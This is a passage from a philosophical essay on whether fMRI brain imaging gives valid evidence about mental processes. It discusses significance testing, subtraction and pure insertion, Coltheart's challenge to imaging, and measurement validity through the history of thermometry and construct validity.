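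An invented example shows the problem. Suppose that region A does some of the calculating, and its signal rises by 0.37% during arithmetic, the average rise that Epp and colleagues found in their red regions. Region B does none, but a little activity spreads to it from elsewhere and its signal rises by 0.02%. Suppose also that individuals vary around these averages with a standard deviation of 0.2%. For n people, the test statistic is

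t = average difference ÷ (standard deviation ÷ √n)

The analyst colours any region where t is above 3.1.

| People scanned | Standard error | Typical t in region A | Typical t in region B | Chance that B gets a colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.05% | 7.4 | 0.4 | about 1% |
| 400 | 0.01% | 37 | 2.0 | about 14% |
| 1,600 | 0.005% | 74 | 4.0 | about 82% |

Region B behaves the same way in all three studies. With 16 people, a coloured patch is good evidence that a region resembles A, because A will almost certainly pass the test and B has only a 1% chance. With 1,600 people, the patch is hardly any evidence, because both will probably pass. Raising the threshold to allow for the thousands of voxels tested only increases the number of people needed for B to pass.

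One response would be to keep studies small. The neuroscientist Karl Friston recommended samples of about 16 to 32 people, but Yarkoni (2012), in *Sixteen is not magic*, argues that this does much more harm than the problem it is meant to solve. In the example, a small sample keeps region B off the map, but it would also miss many regions with real but moderate effects. A blank area would therefore be very weak evidence that a region had no effect.

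Klein's argument develops one that the psychologist Paul Meehl made in 1967. Aktunc describes Meehl as claiming that a powerful enough test can reject any null hypothesis, even one that is exactly true. Klein makes a different point, that the true difference is almost never exactly zero. If it were exactly zero, the test would give false alarms at the same rate however many people took part.

### How large a change has to be

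Machery accepts for the sake of argument that the brain is causally dense, but argues that researchers are in effect testing whether a difference is zero or close to it, not whether it is exactly zero. Imaging is noisy and most studies have little statistical power, so they are unlikely to detect very small changes. A change they do detect is therefore probably fairly large, which suggests that the region is involved in the task.

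This works as long as the changes in regions that do the task are much larger than changes that spread from other regions. Machery calls this an empirical assumption and finds it plausible. He concedes that it fails for voxels right next to an active region, but thinks this matters little because researchers know that their localisations are rough.

The table supports Machery for the study of 16 people and Klein for the study of 1,600. Machery's defence relies on weak studies, so it becomes less convincing as studies improve. A researcher could rescue it by setting a minimum change in advance, say 0.1%, and colouring only regions where the change is clearly larger. Region B would then stay blank at any sample size, but someone would have to justify the minimum. Machery says there is no formal procedure for setting one, because too little is known about how the blood signal relates to mental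 processing, although he thinks researchers can manage without such a procedure.

In the discussion, Klein called Machery's strategy the best way to answer him and agreed that it was right as far as it went, but he raised two further problems. Researchers have no principled account of how large a change must be to matter for a theory. They also need some assurance that the large changes are the important ones, since a large change might be a downstream effect of processing elsewhere, and a small one might be crucial. As an example of a small change that matters, Klein mentioned single cells in the hippocampus, a structure involved in memory, that can switch the surrounding neurons between very different firing patterns by inhibiting them.

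Another participant, Robert O'Shaughnessy, described a region that responds strongly every time because it receives information about the outcome, even though it does not help produce it. Machery agreed that this could happen. Both thought science can still progress with methods that are right much more often than wrong. That is reasonable, but it is hard to know how often imaging correctly identifies a region's function without testing it on brains where that function is already known.

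A third suggestion was to compare regions directly. If the difference between arithmetic and letters is significantly larger in one region than in another, perhaps only the first region is active. Klein replied that this shows only that the second region is less active, and that such comparisons are difficult because noise varies across the brain.

### What Klein would use instead

Klein still sees a use for fMRI. He treats the coloured map as a guide to where further analysis is worthwhile, but thinks the evidence has to come from that analysis, which rarely consists of simple significance tests.

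One option Klein mentions is to check whether the signal fits a predicted curve. Suppose a theory of working memory predicts that activity in a region rises with each digit a person holds in mind, up to four, and then levels off. A researcher can scan people holding one to eight digits and see whether the signal follows that pattern. Many more results would count against this prediction than against the prediction that the signal will differ from zero. This test does not solve the whole problem, as he acknowledges. If activity spreads from the memory region to a neighbouring one, the neighbour's signal may follow a weaker version of the same curve.

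His other papers give imaging a modest role. *Philosophical issues in neuroimaging* (2010) discusses fMRI as exploratory evidence, useful for suggesting hypotheses rather than confirming them. In *Neuroimaging Without Localization*, Klein compares imaging to construct validation, the methods psychologists use to check that a test measures the hidden property it is meant to measure. On this view, a scan gives weak evidence for a theory of cognition, and other techniques can strengthen that evidence. Klein is more optimistic in *Brain regions as difference-makers*, where he argues that at least some imaging experiments can show that a region makes a systematic difference to a psychological process. This is a stronger claim than that the region's signal changed, but it does not locate the process there.

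### Whether distance is a defect

All scientific measurement involves inference, which is the obvious reply to Roskies. According to Neuroskeptic, in *Brain Scans*, the neuroscientist Martha Farah includes the complaint that fMRI does not measure brain activity directly in a report on critiques of brain imaging. The complaint is a weak one to make about imaging in particular, since a thermometer is also indirect, and a digital photograph depends on a lens, a sensor, software and a screen.

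The number of steps in an inference is, by itself, a poor guide to its reliability. If five independent steps are each right 95% of the time, all five will be right about 77% of the time, which is better than a single step that is right 70% of the time. Roskies doubts that there is a single way to describe inferential distance, but Aktunc proposes dividing an experiment into its parts, from design to analysis, and estimating how likely an error is in each. If those probabilities are low enough, the conclusion is justified, however many steps there are.

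That procedure is sensible for the parts whose errors researchers can measure, such as the scanner's tendency to register noise, but it is less useful for the items on Roskies's list. To estimate how often a rise in the blood signal reflects weak input rather than firing, researchers have to record both the blood signal and neural activity in enough regions and tasks to generalise. The rate might also differ between regions, which would make a single error rate for the whole brain misleading.

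The reply also answers only one part of Roskies's argument. She does contrast photographs, which let people see their subjects, with brain images, which show only effects of neural activity. But she adds that people understand how a photograph could mislead much better than anyone understands how a brain image could. In principle, research can remove this difference in understanding. Better physiology would not close the separate gap between actual and apparent distance, because that gap comes from how researchers present their results.

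Reanalysing imaging data can reveal only some of what researchers want to know about neural activity. *Saving Data Analysis* (Wright, 2019) observes that data are causally separated from the events they are supposed to be evidence about, whereas an experimental manipulation puts researchers in contact with what they are studying. An analyst can try a different model or threshold and may find a pattern that the first analysis missed. But if two kinds of neural activity produced identical recordings, no reanalysis can tell them apart. Researchers would need another measurement, such as recordings from electrodes in the same tissue, or an experiment that changes one kind of activity but not the other.

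## The view that brain images cannot decide between theories of the mind

Some critics of imaging would still object even if physiologists could convert the blood signal into an exact record of which neurons were active and when. They want to know how people read, remember or calculate, and they doubt that finding out where in the brain this happens will help. Their reasons differ, and answering one often does not answer the others.

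### Whether the mind has parts to locate

Uttal (2003), in *The New Phrenology*, asks whether psychologists can define and isolate mental processes well enough to link them to particular brain regions. The title compares imaging to the nineteenth-century practice of reading character from the shape of the skull. According to a review of the book in *Metapsychology*, Uttal treats the limits of scanners as a side issue and the poor definition of mental processes as the main problem. If "attention" covers several unrelated things, nobody will find the place where it happens. Henson (2006), replying to Coltheart, notes that Uttal accepts that some early sensory and motor processing may divide into modules. Uttal's doubts are about higher processes such as reasoning.

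Bechtel replied in *Decomposing the brain* (2002) that researchers are likely to make progress by proposing divisions that are too simple, and probably wrong, and then revising them. Researchers also try to locate smaller things than Uttal's examples suggest. Bechtel's *Aligning Multiple Research Techniques in Cognitive Neuroscience* (2002) quotes the neuroscientists Petersen and Fiez as saying that there is no "tennis forehand area" to discover. Any task draws on many elementary operations, and these operations, rather than the task, may have their own locations in the brain.

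Bechtel's example of the hippocampus shows how a revision can work. A patient known as HM could not form new memories after a surgeon removed his hippocampus. He still remembered events from long before the operation, so the hippocampus could not be where the brain keeps old memories. But he had also lost his memories of the years just before the operation, which suggested that the hippocampus takes a long time to establish a memory elsewhere in the brain. Researchers who had treated memory as a single process therefore had reason to divide it into storage and a slow transfer. Some researchers still think that the hippocampus mainly encodes spatial location.

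Uttal (2002), in *Response to Bechtel and Lloyd*, says both sides agree that nobody has satisfactorily answered whether cognitive modules exist. They disagree about what to do in the meantime. Bechtel's policy is sensible as long as the revisions converge. If every new study led to another division, that would be evidence for Uttal's view, though neither of them says how long to wait for the revisions to converge. A possible middle way is the "contextualist decomposition" proposed in *Getting over Atomism*, in which researchers still divide the brain into working parts but allow a part's function to change with the circumstances.

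### The charge of circularity

Hardcastle and Stewart, in *What Do Brain Data Really Show?*, describe a bias in neuroscience towards finding separate functions in separate places. They blame single-cell recording and studies of brain damage as well as imaging. The rival view is that the brain's units are widely distributed and each serves several functions at once, but the usual experiments are poorly suited to investigating it.

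Their complaint is fair for an ordinary brain map. Suppose that arithmetic raised the signal slightly throughout the cortex, and a little more in some areas than in others. After thresholding, the map could still show just a few coloured patches, and an analyst who already believed in localised functions would take them for the places where calculation happens. Burock sees a similar leap in a 1997 study by Nancy Kanwisher and colleagues, who found a patch of cortex that responded selectively to faces and called it a "module" specialised for perceiving them. Burock points out that the experiment established only a correlation. It did not rule out that someone without that response could see faces normally.

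But imaging data don't have to favour localisation. Lloyd (2002), in *Studying the Mind from the Inside Out*, devised a test of how modular brain images are. In a limited pilot study using existing fMRI data, the result went against localisation. The circularity therefore comes from a common way of analysing and describing scans, and other analyses can avoid it. There is also evidence for localisation from outside imaging. Roskies points out that damage to one area can disrupt a specific ability and spare the rest, which researchers could not have caused by assuming localisation.

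### Subtraction and pure insertion

Van Orden and Paap (1997), in *Functional Neuroimages Fail to Discover Pieces of Mind*, attack the method that produces most maps. They wrote about PET, but their argument applies equally to fMRI. The commentary by WVAS (2012), which relies on their paper, uses the example of judging whether words rhyme. To find the region that makes the judgement, a researcher might scan people as they judge rhymes, scan them again as they merely listen to the words, and subtract. For any region, the calculation is

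listening = h

rhyming = h + j + i

rhyming − listening = j + i

Here h is the signal due to hearing the words, j is the signal due to judging the rhyme, and i is any change that judging causes in the hearing. Pure insertion is the assumption that i is zero. The subtraction gives only the sum of j and i, so it cannot show whether i is zero.

There is good reason to think the assumption fails here. People hear a sound more easily when they expect it, and someone waiting for a rhyme with "cat" expects a word with the same ending. Suppose, with invented figures, that a region devoted to hearing gives a signal of 0.5% during listening. If expectation makes the region's work easier, the signal might drop to 0.35% during rhyming, and the map would show a fall of 0.15 percentage points. If listening closely for the ending makes the region work harder, the signal might rise to 0.65%. The researcher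 would then see an increase on the map and conclude that the region judges rhymes, although it only processes the sound of words.

Van Orden and Paap conclude that subtraction works only if the mind consists of modules that pass information strictly forwards. Researchers also need a true theory of the tasks before they can know which task to subtract, but the images are supposed to help them find that theory. Henson reports that Van Orden and Paap prefer to see the brain as a system in which every component affects every other, so that no experiment changes only one component.

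Roskies takes them to deny that functions map systematically onto brain structures, and cites the effects of brain damage as evidence against this. Their argument does not need so strong a claim. Even if hearing and judging each had their own region, they could influence each other, and the subtraction would still fail.

Henson replies more convincingly that a cell is also a complex system full of feedback, and biologists began to understand it by isolating its components. Researchers who suspect that two processes interact can vary both and check. In the rhyme study, they could make the words clear or muffled in each task. If muffling changed the hearing region's signal by different amounts in the two tasks, hearing and judging would not be independent, at least as far as the signal shows. This check can expose a failure of pure insertion but cannot prove that it holds, because judging might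 alter the hearing of clear and muffled words equally. Henson says the same problem affects psychology's experiments on behaviour, and admits to having no satisfactory solution.

Subtraction can mislead even when pure insertion holds. The case for HERA, which assigned recall to the right prefrontal cortex, relied partly on subtracting the recall of general knowledge from the recall of personal events. Bechtel reports that Randy Buckner showed in 1996 that the left prefrontal cortex was active in both kinds of recall. Subtraction had cancelled out this shared activity, making the area appear to have no role.

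### Coltheart's challenge

Coltheart claimed in 2006 that no imaging study had yet produced data that could distinguish between competing psychological theories, and he invited others to name one. A valid example would need two theories stated purely in psychological terms, one predicting a pattern of imaging data and the other predicting its absence, and a study that found which prediction was right. The result need not be conclusive, but it must give good reason to favour one theory.

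Page's *What can't functional neuroimaging tell the cognitive psychologist?* tries to explain why examples are so hard to find. Psychologists could record anything during an experiment, including body temperature, but they normally record things their theories make predictions about, and most cognitive theories predict nothing about where in the brain a process happens. Page imagines a colleague sending a spreadsheet that matches each stage of speaking a word to a brain area, then sending a corrected version the next day because the columns were misaligned. Page thinks the correction would not change anyone's understanding of how people produce words. He cites the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who granted that the mind is in the head but asked what depends on knowing exactly where.

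Coltheart's own theory of reading, for example, holds that people read aloud by two routes, one that looks up whole words and one that converts spelling into sound by rule. In his view, imaging that showed two separate regions would not support the theory, because the two routes could also lie intermingled in the same patch of cortex. Finding a single region would therefore not have counted against it.

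Roskies replies that nobody could meet the challenge as Coltheart words it. A purely psychological theory mentions only mental functions and their inputs and outputs, so it could not predict an imaging result, which consists of locations. Her example is a study, cited by the psychologist Carlo Umiltà, which indicated that deliberately directed attention and attention captured by an outside event involve different brain networks. Umiltà took this as evidence for two cognitive systems rather than one. Coltheart answered that the one-system and two-system theories were really about the brain, because Umiltà could have replaced "cognitive system" with "brain system" without changing the rest of his paper. Roskies compares this to complaining that a statement about whales is really about octopuses, because it would have been if someone had swapped the words.

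She repairs the challenge by adding the linking assumption that activity in the same structures is evidence of the same function, and activity in different structures is evidence of different functions. With this assumption, Umiltà's data favour two systems. Coltheart says he accepts some systematic mapping from function to structure, so she thinks he should accept this result as evidence.

How much evidence a difference in brain regions provides for two functions depends on how often a single function shows up in different regions, which nobody knows. Suppose that two different functions do so in 90% of comparisons. If a single function does so in only 30%, finding different regions triples the odds that there are two functions. If a single function does so in 80%, the odds barely move. Roskies considers the first situation much more likely, given how specialised the brain is. Page's best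 example fits the second situation, since high and low tones activate different parts of the auditory cortex although the brain appears to detect both in the same way.

### Henson's mapping assumption

Henson had defended imaging in *What can functional neuroimaging tell the experimental psychologist?* (2005) on the assumption that functions map systematically onto brain structures. In the strong version of this assumption, which researchers need to infer a process from a location with certainty, each process corresponds to one specific network of regions. In the weak version, the same process does not use different regions in different conditions of one experiment. The tones seem to violate even the weak version. Henson answers that detecting high tones and detecting low tones count as different functions. Page objects that the functions are then different by definition, which makes the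 scan irrelevant. The number of functions would also keep growing as scanners became sharper, with one for every pair of sounds that a person can tell apart.

The weak version supports what Henson (2006), in *Forward inference using functional neuroimaging*, calls forward inference. If one theory holds that two conditions differ in the presence of some process, and a rival theory denies it, then a qualitative difference in brain activity between the conditions favours the first theory. It doesn't matter which regions are involved. Two maps with different coloured patches are not enough, however, because a region may have narrowly missed the threshold in one of them. Henson sets these requirements:

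- The difference between the conditions must itself differ significantly between two regions.
- Compared with a baseline, both regions must change in the same direction in at least one condition. Otherwise one process might simply be raising activity in one region and lowering it in the other.
- Ideally, one region responds more in the first condition and the other more in the second, since a mere difference in size could arise from differences in how blood vessels respond.

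Henson (2011) adds that such patterns count against a single process only if each measurement moves steadily in one direction as the process it measures changes.

### A proposed counterexample: remembering and knowing

Henson's main example is how people recognise things they have seen before. In a typical experiment, participants study a list of words and later see those words mixed with new ones. They answer "Remember" if they recall some detail of seeing the word, "Know" if it is merely familiar, and "New" otherwise. Dual-process theories hold that recollection and familiarity are two kinds of memory. Single-process theories hold that each word has one memory strength, and that people answer "Remember" when it is above a high threshold and "Know" when it is between that threshold and a lower one. Behavioural experiments had not decided between the theories, because a single process with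 two thresholds can account for most of the results that seem to require two processes.

In 1999 Henson and colleagues scanned 11 volunteers during this test. A region in the posterior cingulate, towards the back of the brain, was more active for "Remember" than for "Know". A region in the right frontal cortex showed the opposite pattern. Henson later argued that this difference was qualitative and was therefore evidence for two processes.

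Page noticed something odd about the frontal region. If it registered familiarity, it should have responded to remembered words, which are familiar too. Instead it responded to them least of all, even less than to new words. Henson and colleagues had also begun to suspect that the region was doing something else, namely checking doubtful memories before an answer. They ran a second experiment, in which people judged words old or new and rated their confidence. The two interpretations predicted different frontal activity:

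| Answer | If the region follows memory strength | If the region checks doubtful memories |
|---|---|---|
| Old, high confidence | Highest | Low |
| Old, low confidence | Fairly high | High |
| New, low confidence | Fairly low | High |
| New, high confidence | Lowest | Low |

The results fitted the checking interpretation. A theory with a single memory strength could then explain both experiments if it included a checking step for words near the threshold between old and new. It could also explain Page's oddity, since remembered words are furthest above that threshold and need the least checking.

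Coltheart took this as a reason to reject the example. Henson replied that a single memory process plus a checking process is a new theory, and that scientists normally respond to a new theory by testing it. He also argued that Coltheart's behavioural examples were no more secure. Coltheart had argued that reading irregularly spelled words aloud does not require knowing their meanings, citing four patients who could read such words despite having lost much of their knowledge of word meanings. Henson pointed to a study of 48 patients with semantic dementia, a disease that destroys this knowledge. The worst affected patients also had the most trouble with irregular words. Three of the patients read normally at first, but their reading deteriorated as the disease progressed.

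This is a good defence of imaging in general, but not of the 1999 study, which was evidence against only the simplest single-process theory, on which "Remember" and "Know" answers differ only in memory strength. Page doubts that even the theory's supporters believed this. One of them, Wayne Donaldson, had written that recollection is a distinct kind of memory and that the "Remember" and "Know" answers do not capture it.

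Later studies come closer to meeting the challenge. According to Henson, they found one region that follows familiarity and others that follow recollection, after controlling for decision processes such as checking. For anyone who accepts the weak mapping assumption, these results make it more likely that there are two memory processes, which is all Coltheart asked for. Page can still reply that two regions might respond differently to a single memory strength, with one responding to any word above the lower threshold and the other only to words above the higher one. To rule this out, researchers would need independent support for the mapping assumption. Henson thinks that imaging alone may never provide it, and that combining imaging with evidence from brain damage or magnetic brain stimulation is more promising.

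## The view that imaging is measurement whose validity must be built up

Henson's case for two memory processes depends on a mapping assumption that imaging alone may never be able to establish. Many philosophers of measurement consider this ordinary, because they think every instrument, even a thermometer, depends on assumptions that cannot be tested with that instrument alone. On this view, classifying imaging as observation or inference says little about how good it is. It is more useful to ask which assumptions a particular use of the scanner needs and how well researchers have tested them.

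### How temperature became measurable

The usual example comes from the philosopher Hasok Chang's 2004 history of the thermometer. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on Chang's book of that name, divides the difficulty into four steps:

1. Scientists want to measure a quantity X, such as temperature.
2. They cannot observe X directly, so they infer it from something they can observe, Y, such as the height of a column of mercury.
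3. The inference needs a law that gives X as a function of Y: X = f(Y).
4. They cannot discover or test f by experiment, because they would need to know the values of X as well as Y.

Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement, and other philosophers call it the problem of coordination. Suppose someone marks the freezing and boiling points of water on three thermometers, filled with mercury, alcohol and water, and divides the space between the marks into 100 equal degrees. When the mercury thermometer reads 50, the alcohol thermometer reads 44 and the water thermometer reads 26. At most one of them is right, but nobody can tell which without a thermometer they already trust.

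Even the boiling point of water was hard to establish. In 1776, as Granados Mateo recounts in *How scientists made temperature measurable*, the best thermometers gave values for it that differed by several degrees Fahrenheit. The natural philosopher Jean-André De Luc spent four weeks shaking a flask of water to remove the dissolved air, and the water then reached 112.2°C before boiling explosively. Scientists eventually found that steam at standard pressure was a steadier reference point than boiling water.

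De Luc also tried to find out which liquid gave true temperatures. He reasoned that mixing equal amounts of freezing and boiling water should give a temperature halfway between the two, which was 40 degrees on a scale where water boiled at 80. At that point the mercury thermometer read 38.6, the alcohol one 33.7 and the water one 19.2, so he chose mercury. But his calculation assumed that water needs the same heat for every degree it warms. John Dalton rejected that assumption, and testing it would have required a trustworthy thermometer.

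In the 1840s Henri Victor Regnault set himself a more modest task, which was to check whether thermometers of the same type agreed with one another when he varied how they were made. At around 350°C, mercury thermometers made with two kinds of glass differed by more than six degrees. Air thermometers filled to different densities never differed by more than about 0.3 degrees. This showed that mercury thermometers could not all be correct, though it did not prove that air thermometers were. His reasoning assumed only that a real property has a single value in a given situation. If two types of thermometer had each been consistent but had disagreed with each other, he would have had no way to choose between them.

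Chang calls this kind of progress epistemic iteration. Scientists start from a standard they know to be imperfect, use it to build a better one, and then use the better one to correct the first. Regnault's air thermometer relied on mercury thermometers for a small correction, where their errors hardly mattered. In another case, Claude Pouillet needed to find the freezing point of mercury, which a mercury thermometer cannot measure. He used an air thermometer, a thermocouple and several alcohol thermometers. All were fallible at such temperatures, but their readings converged on about −40°C.

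### Indications and outcomes

The philosopher Eran Tal and others have developed a general account of measurement that fits this history. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* calls such accounts model-based, because they hold that a researcher needs a model to infer a measurement outcome from an instrument's indication. An indication is a state of the instrument, such as the digits on a display. An outcome is a claim about the object, usually with an uncertainty attached, such as that its mass is 20 ± 1 grams. The model has to cover the instrument, the object and their surroundings. A metal ruler, for example, expands when warm, so the same mark corresponds to a slightly greater length on a hot day.

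The same indication can therefore lead to different outcomes under different models. In fMRI the indication is a voxel's brightness. Suppose a researcher has already inferred from it that the oxygen extraction fraction fell to 0.8 times its earlier value, and that blood volume did not change. By Fick's principle, any of these combinations would have that effect:

| Blood flow | Oxygen use | Extraction fraction compared with before |
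|---|---|---|
| up 40% | up 12% | 1.12 ÷ 1.40 = 0.8 |
| up 25% | unchanged | 1.00 ÷ 1.25 = 0.8 |
| up 10% | down 12% | 0.88 ÷ 1.10 = 0.8 |

A researcher who assumes that any rise in oxygen use comes with a larger rise in blood flow will report something like the first row, while one who measures flow separately might report the third. Their reports differ because they disagree about the model, not because either misread the scanner.

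Model-based accounts require the model to fit what scientists already know about the quantity, and the outcomes to agree across different instruments, settings and models. On this view theory-ladenness is not a defect, since physical measurements usually become more accurate as the theory behind them becomes more detailed. Aktunc argued similarly about the scanner, but the model-based account applies the same standard to every later step, including those with little theory behind them.

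### The coordination problem in brain imaging

For fMRI, X might be neural activity and Y the blood signal, with the haemodynamic response as the law connecting them. Researchers cannot discover that law from scans alone. But they have one advantage over De Luc, because they can also record from neurons with electrodes, mainly in animals, without relying on the blood signal.

In another respect they are worse off, because they have not settled what X is. An electrode can pick up the firing of nearby neurons or slower voltage changes that mostly reflect the input those neurons receive. If the blood signal followed the input more closely than the firing, a researcher could conclude either that fMRI is a poor measure of neural activity or that it is a good measure of input. Chang's history supports the second conclusion, since people also used thermometers to refine their rough idea of hot and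 cold. However, researchers who kept redefining neural activity as whatever the blood signal follows would make fMRI valid by definition. Regnault's assumption of a single value may not hold here, because "the amount of neural activity in this voxel" may cover several quantities, in which case two accurate instruments can give different answers.

The problem is harder for mental processes. *The Problem of Coordination and the Pursuit of Structural Constraints in Psychology* attributes psychology's slow progress partly to its failure to recognise the coordination problem, and uses thermometry to show how much work a solution takes. Psychologists have no condition, comparable to the steam point in thermometry, in which everyone agrees how much working memory a person is using. They also lack a theory secure enough to use in correcting their instruments. Thomas Kuhn argued that scientists typically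 test new measuring methods against a theory they already accept. For example, some of the best measurements of how elements combine conflicted with Dalton's law that elements combine in whole-number proportions, and chemists improved their techniques by assuming that the law was right.

Consciousness researchers, who need to know when a participant is aware of a stimulus, still disagree about whether iteration can work without such a theory. Michel, in *Calibration in Consciousness Science*, answers two sceptical arguments and concludes that there is nothing wrong with how scientists calibrate their detection procedures. Mckilliam, in *Explanation, Understanding, and the Methodological Problem in Consciousness Science*, thinks that neither theory testing nor epistemic iteration is clearly adequate. The success of thermometry does not settle the dispute, because temperature turned out to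 be a single quantity that obeys simple laws, and nobody knows whether the same is true of awareness.

### Two accounts of validity

Psychologists faced these difficulties long before brain scanners existed, because intelligence and anxiety can't be observed directly either. In 1955 Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl described construct validity. Barrett (2009), in *Understanding the Mind by Measuring the Brain*, explains it as a measure's ability to assess a particular psychological process or state, and only that one. No single correlation is enough to establish it, so researchers use a theory of the construct to predict a network of relationships and then check them. A measure of anxiety should correlate with other measures of anxiety (convergent validity) and much less with measures of other states, such as boredom (discriminant validity).

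Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, proposed a simpler definition, under which a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test's results. They concluded that validation research should study how the attribute affects those results rather than how it relates to other attributes.

The two accounts can lead to different conclusions about the same measure. Suppose a laboratory uses the signal in the amygdala, a small structure deep in the temporal lobe, to measure how afraid people are. The signal is higher for frightening pictures, rises with people's own ratings of fear and with their heart rate, and is only weakly related to how bored they are. Under construct validity, these results support the measure, and each further confirmed prediction strengthens that support. But suppose the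 amygdala really responds to how important a picture seems, and frightening pictures usually seem important. If importance correlates at 0.8 with the signal and at 0.7 with fear, the signal and fear will correlate at 0.8 × 0.7, or 0.56, even if fear has no effect on the amygdala. On Borsboom's account, the measure is then invalid, however many predictions have been confirmed.

The two accounts can also disagree in the opposite direction. If fear drives the signal but nobody has a good theory of fear, the measure is valid on Borsboom's account, but its construct validity is unproven. Early thermometers were in this position because temperature moved the mercury before anyone could say what temperature was.

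Borsboom's definition describes what researchers want from a measure but gives them no way to tell when they have it. In practice, they would probably find the fault in the amygdala measure by showing people important but pleasant pictures, which is a test of discriminant validity. The definition may also be too easy to satisfy in the brain. If Klein is right that activity in any region slightly affects every other region, then fear causes some variation in almost every voxel, which makes almost every voxel a valid measure of fear under the definition. *Rethinking psychological measurement* (Higgins, Kaplan and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by requiring a causal relationship "of sufficient strength". Researchers still have to decide what strength is sufficient, much as Machery's defence of significance tests needed a minimum size of change.

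Higgins and colleagues also distinguish the validity a procedure could have from the validity of the scores it gives on a particular occasion. This distinction is useful for imaging because a memory task might give valid results in healthy young adults, but not in a patient whose blood vessels respond weakly or a participant who misunderstood the instructions.

Other philosophers object to the condition that the attribute must exist. In *Measuring the non-existent*, Zhao proposes starting with how researchers validate measurements in practice and leaving claims about existence for later. This approach suits constructs such as working memory, which psychologists may later divide or abandon. Larroulet Philippi argues that a successful account of validity must refer to the purpose of the measurement, because an instrument must meet different requirements for different purposes.

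For example, Voets, Price and colleagues (2025) ask in *Challenges and opportunities for advancing functional MRI in clinical practice* whether fMRI should aim to reproduce the results of invasive tests, which are themselves imperfect, or to complement them by improving patients' outcomes. If the aim is better outcomes, a map that helps a surgeon preserve speech is good enough, even if nobody knows which part of speaking the coloured region supports.

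### Voxels as test items

Barrett compares the voxels in a scan to the items in a psychological test, and warns that imaging researchers risk repeating a mistake that test designers made in the 1930s. The designers of the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI) gave a large and varied collection of items to psychiatric patients and their friends and relatives. They kept the items that distinguished the groups, whatever the items were about. One set became "the schizophrenia scale" because it best separated people with that diagnosis from people without it. But the groups might have differed in other ways, so the scale could separate them without measuring schizophrenia. Similarly, an imaging researcher might select the voxels that respond to unpleasant pictures and then describe them as measuring unpleasant emotion.

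Barrett expresses the difficulty with an equation from test theory:

X = (T + Ec) + Er

In the observed score X, T is the part due to what the researcher wants to measure, Ec is systematic error and Er is random error. Reliability is the share of the variation in X that repeats. Both T and Ec repeat, so repeating the measurement does not separate them. If T accounts for 50% of the variation, Ec for 30% and Er for 20%, reliability is 0.8, which looks good, but only five-eighths of the repeatable variation comes from what the researcher wants to measure.

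In imaging, systematic error can come from participants' bodies, and Barrett mentions hormonal cycles and hydration, which changes blood volume. Their effects can last a whole session, so comparing two halves of one person's data would miss them, as NPAIRS can miss the effects of breathing. Barrett therefore recommends selecting voxels in one group of people and testing what those voxels measure in another group. Systematic error can also come from the measurement method. People who tend to choose high numbers on rating scales will do so for both the unpleasantness of pictures and their own distress, so the two ratings will agree partly because both use a rating scale.

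Testing a finding on new participants guards against chance results, but it cannot show what the voxels measure, because the new data may contain the same systematic errors. In *Thinking Latent*, Yarkoni (2018) attributes many inferential errors in fMRI to researchers confusing a measure with the construct it stands for. One example is the claim that brain activity predicts some outcome after "controlling for" another factor. If a questionnaire measures anxiety imperfectly, adjusting for its scores removes only part of anxiety's influence, and researchers may wrongly attribute the rest to the brain measure. Yarkoni's remedies include putting more emphasis on prediction and less on explaining how the brain works. That would make many imaging studies more useful, but it partly avoids the question of validity, because a measure can predict well without anyone knowing what it measures.

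Barrett is optimistic, and points out that psychologists spent seventy years replacing the MMPI's items and testing its scales separately for reliability and validity. The comparison is fair, though it also means that validating imaging measures might take decades. Barrett adds that schizophrenia turned out to have no essence for the MMPI's scale to measure, and imaging researchers may find the same about some of their constructs.

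### Brain and behaviour in one statistical model

In 2011 Rogier Kievit, Denny Borsboom and colleagues proposed treating brain and behavioural measures as indicators in a single statistical model. The model includes a latent variable, which stands for an attribute that nobody measures directly, such as intelligence. The model has two main versions, and each corresponds to a philosophical theory of how mind and brain are related.

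In a reflective model, the attribute causes all the indicators. This suits the identity theory, on which mental states simply are brain states, so that a scan and a written test both register the same thing. The model makes predictions that can fail. If the latent variable is the only reason that four measures are correlated, each correlation is the product of two numbers, one for each measure, that represent how strongly it reflects the attribute. Suppose these numbers are 0.5 and 0.6 for two brain measures, and 0.8 and 0.7 for two written tests. Then

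(brain 1 with brain 2) × (test 1 with test 2) = 0.30 × 0.56 = 0.168

(brain 1 with test 1) × (brain 2 with test 2) = 0.40 × 0.42 = 0.168

The two products must be equal. If head movement affected both brain measures and raised their correlation to 0.45, the first product would be 0.252, and the model would fit badly. Researchers can therefore detect some of the shared error that Barrett describes.

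In a formative model, the brain measures together determine the attribute, much as income, education and occupation determine someone's social status. The attribute then affects behaviour. This model suits supervenience, the view that two people cannot differ mentally without differing in their brains, although different brain states can give rise to the same mental state.

A commentary in the same journal objected that in a formative model the choice of brain measures defines the attribute, so adding another scan changes what the researcher is measuring. It added that an attribute calculated from brain measures seems to be a fact about the brain, and that it is unclear why anyone should call it psychological. More generally, the commentary argued that a latent variable describes a few relationships between measurements and may not correspond to anything in the world. To explain memory, researchers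 would have to identify the parts of the brain involved and what each does. In their reply, *Modeling mind and matter* (2011), Kievit and colleagues took the commentaries as a sign that such models are workable.

The objections are strongest against the formative version. A reflective model at least tests whether the measures behave as if they had a common cause, which does not require explaining how memory works. But it cannot identify that cause. If tiredness affected all four measures, the two products could still be equal, and the researcher might mistake differences in tiredness for differences in intelligence.

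Both versions also assume that the attribute comes in amounts. The psychologist Joel Michell complains that psychologists rarely test this seriously. Borsboom and Mellenbergh reply that fitting a model that assumes amounts tests this indirectly, because the model would often fail if the attribute did not come in amounts.

### Agreement between proxies that share an assumption

Tiredness in that example illustrates a wider problem with relying on agreement between measures. Instruments can agree even when they are all wrong in the same way. *Calibrating The Theory of Model Mediated Measurement* (Jalloh, 2024) raises this problem for Tal's account. To correct one instrument by comparing it with another, a researcher must already assume that both measure the same quantity, which is part of what the comparison is meant to establish.

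Jalloh's solution comes from physics. Two quantities can be the same only if they have the same dimension, such as mass or length, and researchers can check this without relying on whether the instruments agree. The check offers little help in brain imaging because researchers usually report the BOLD signal as a percentage, which has no dimension, and nobody has established a unit of fear or attention.

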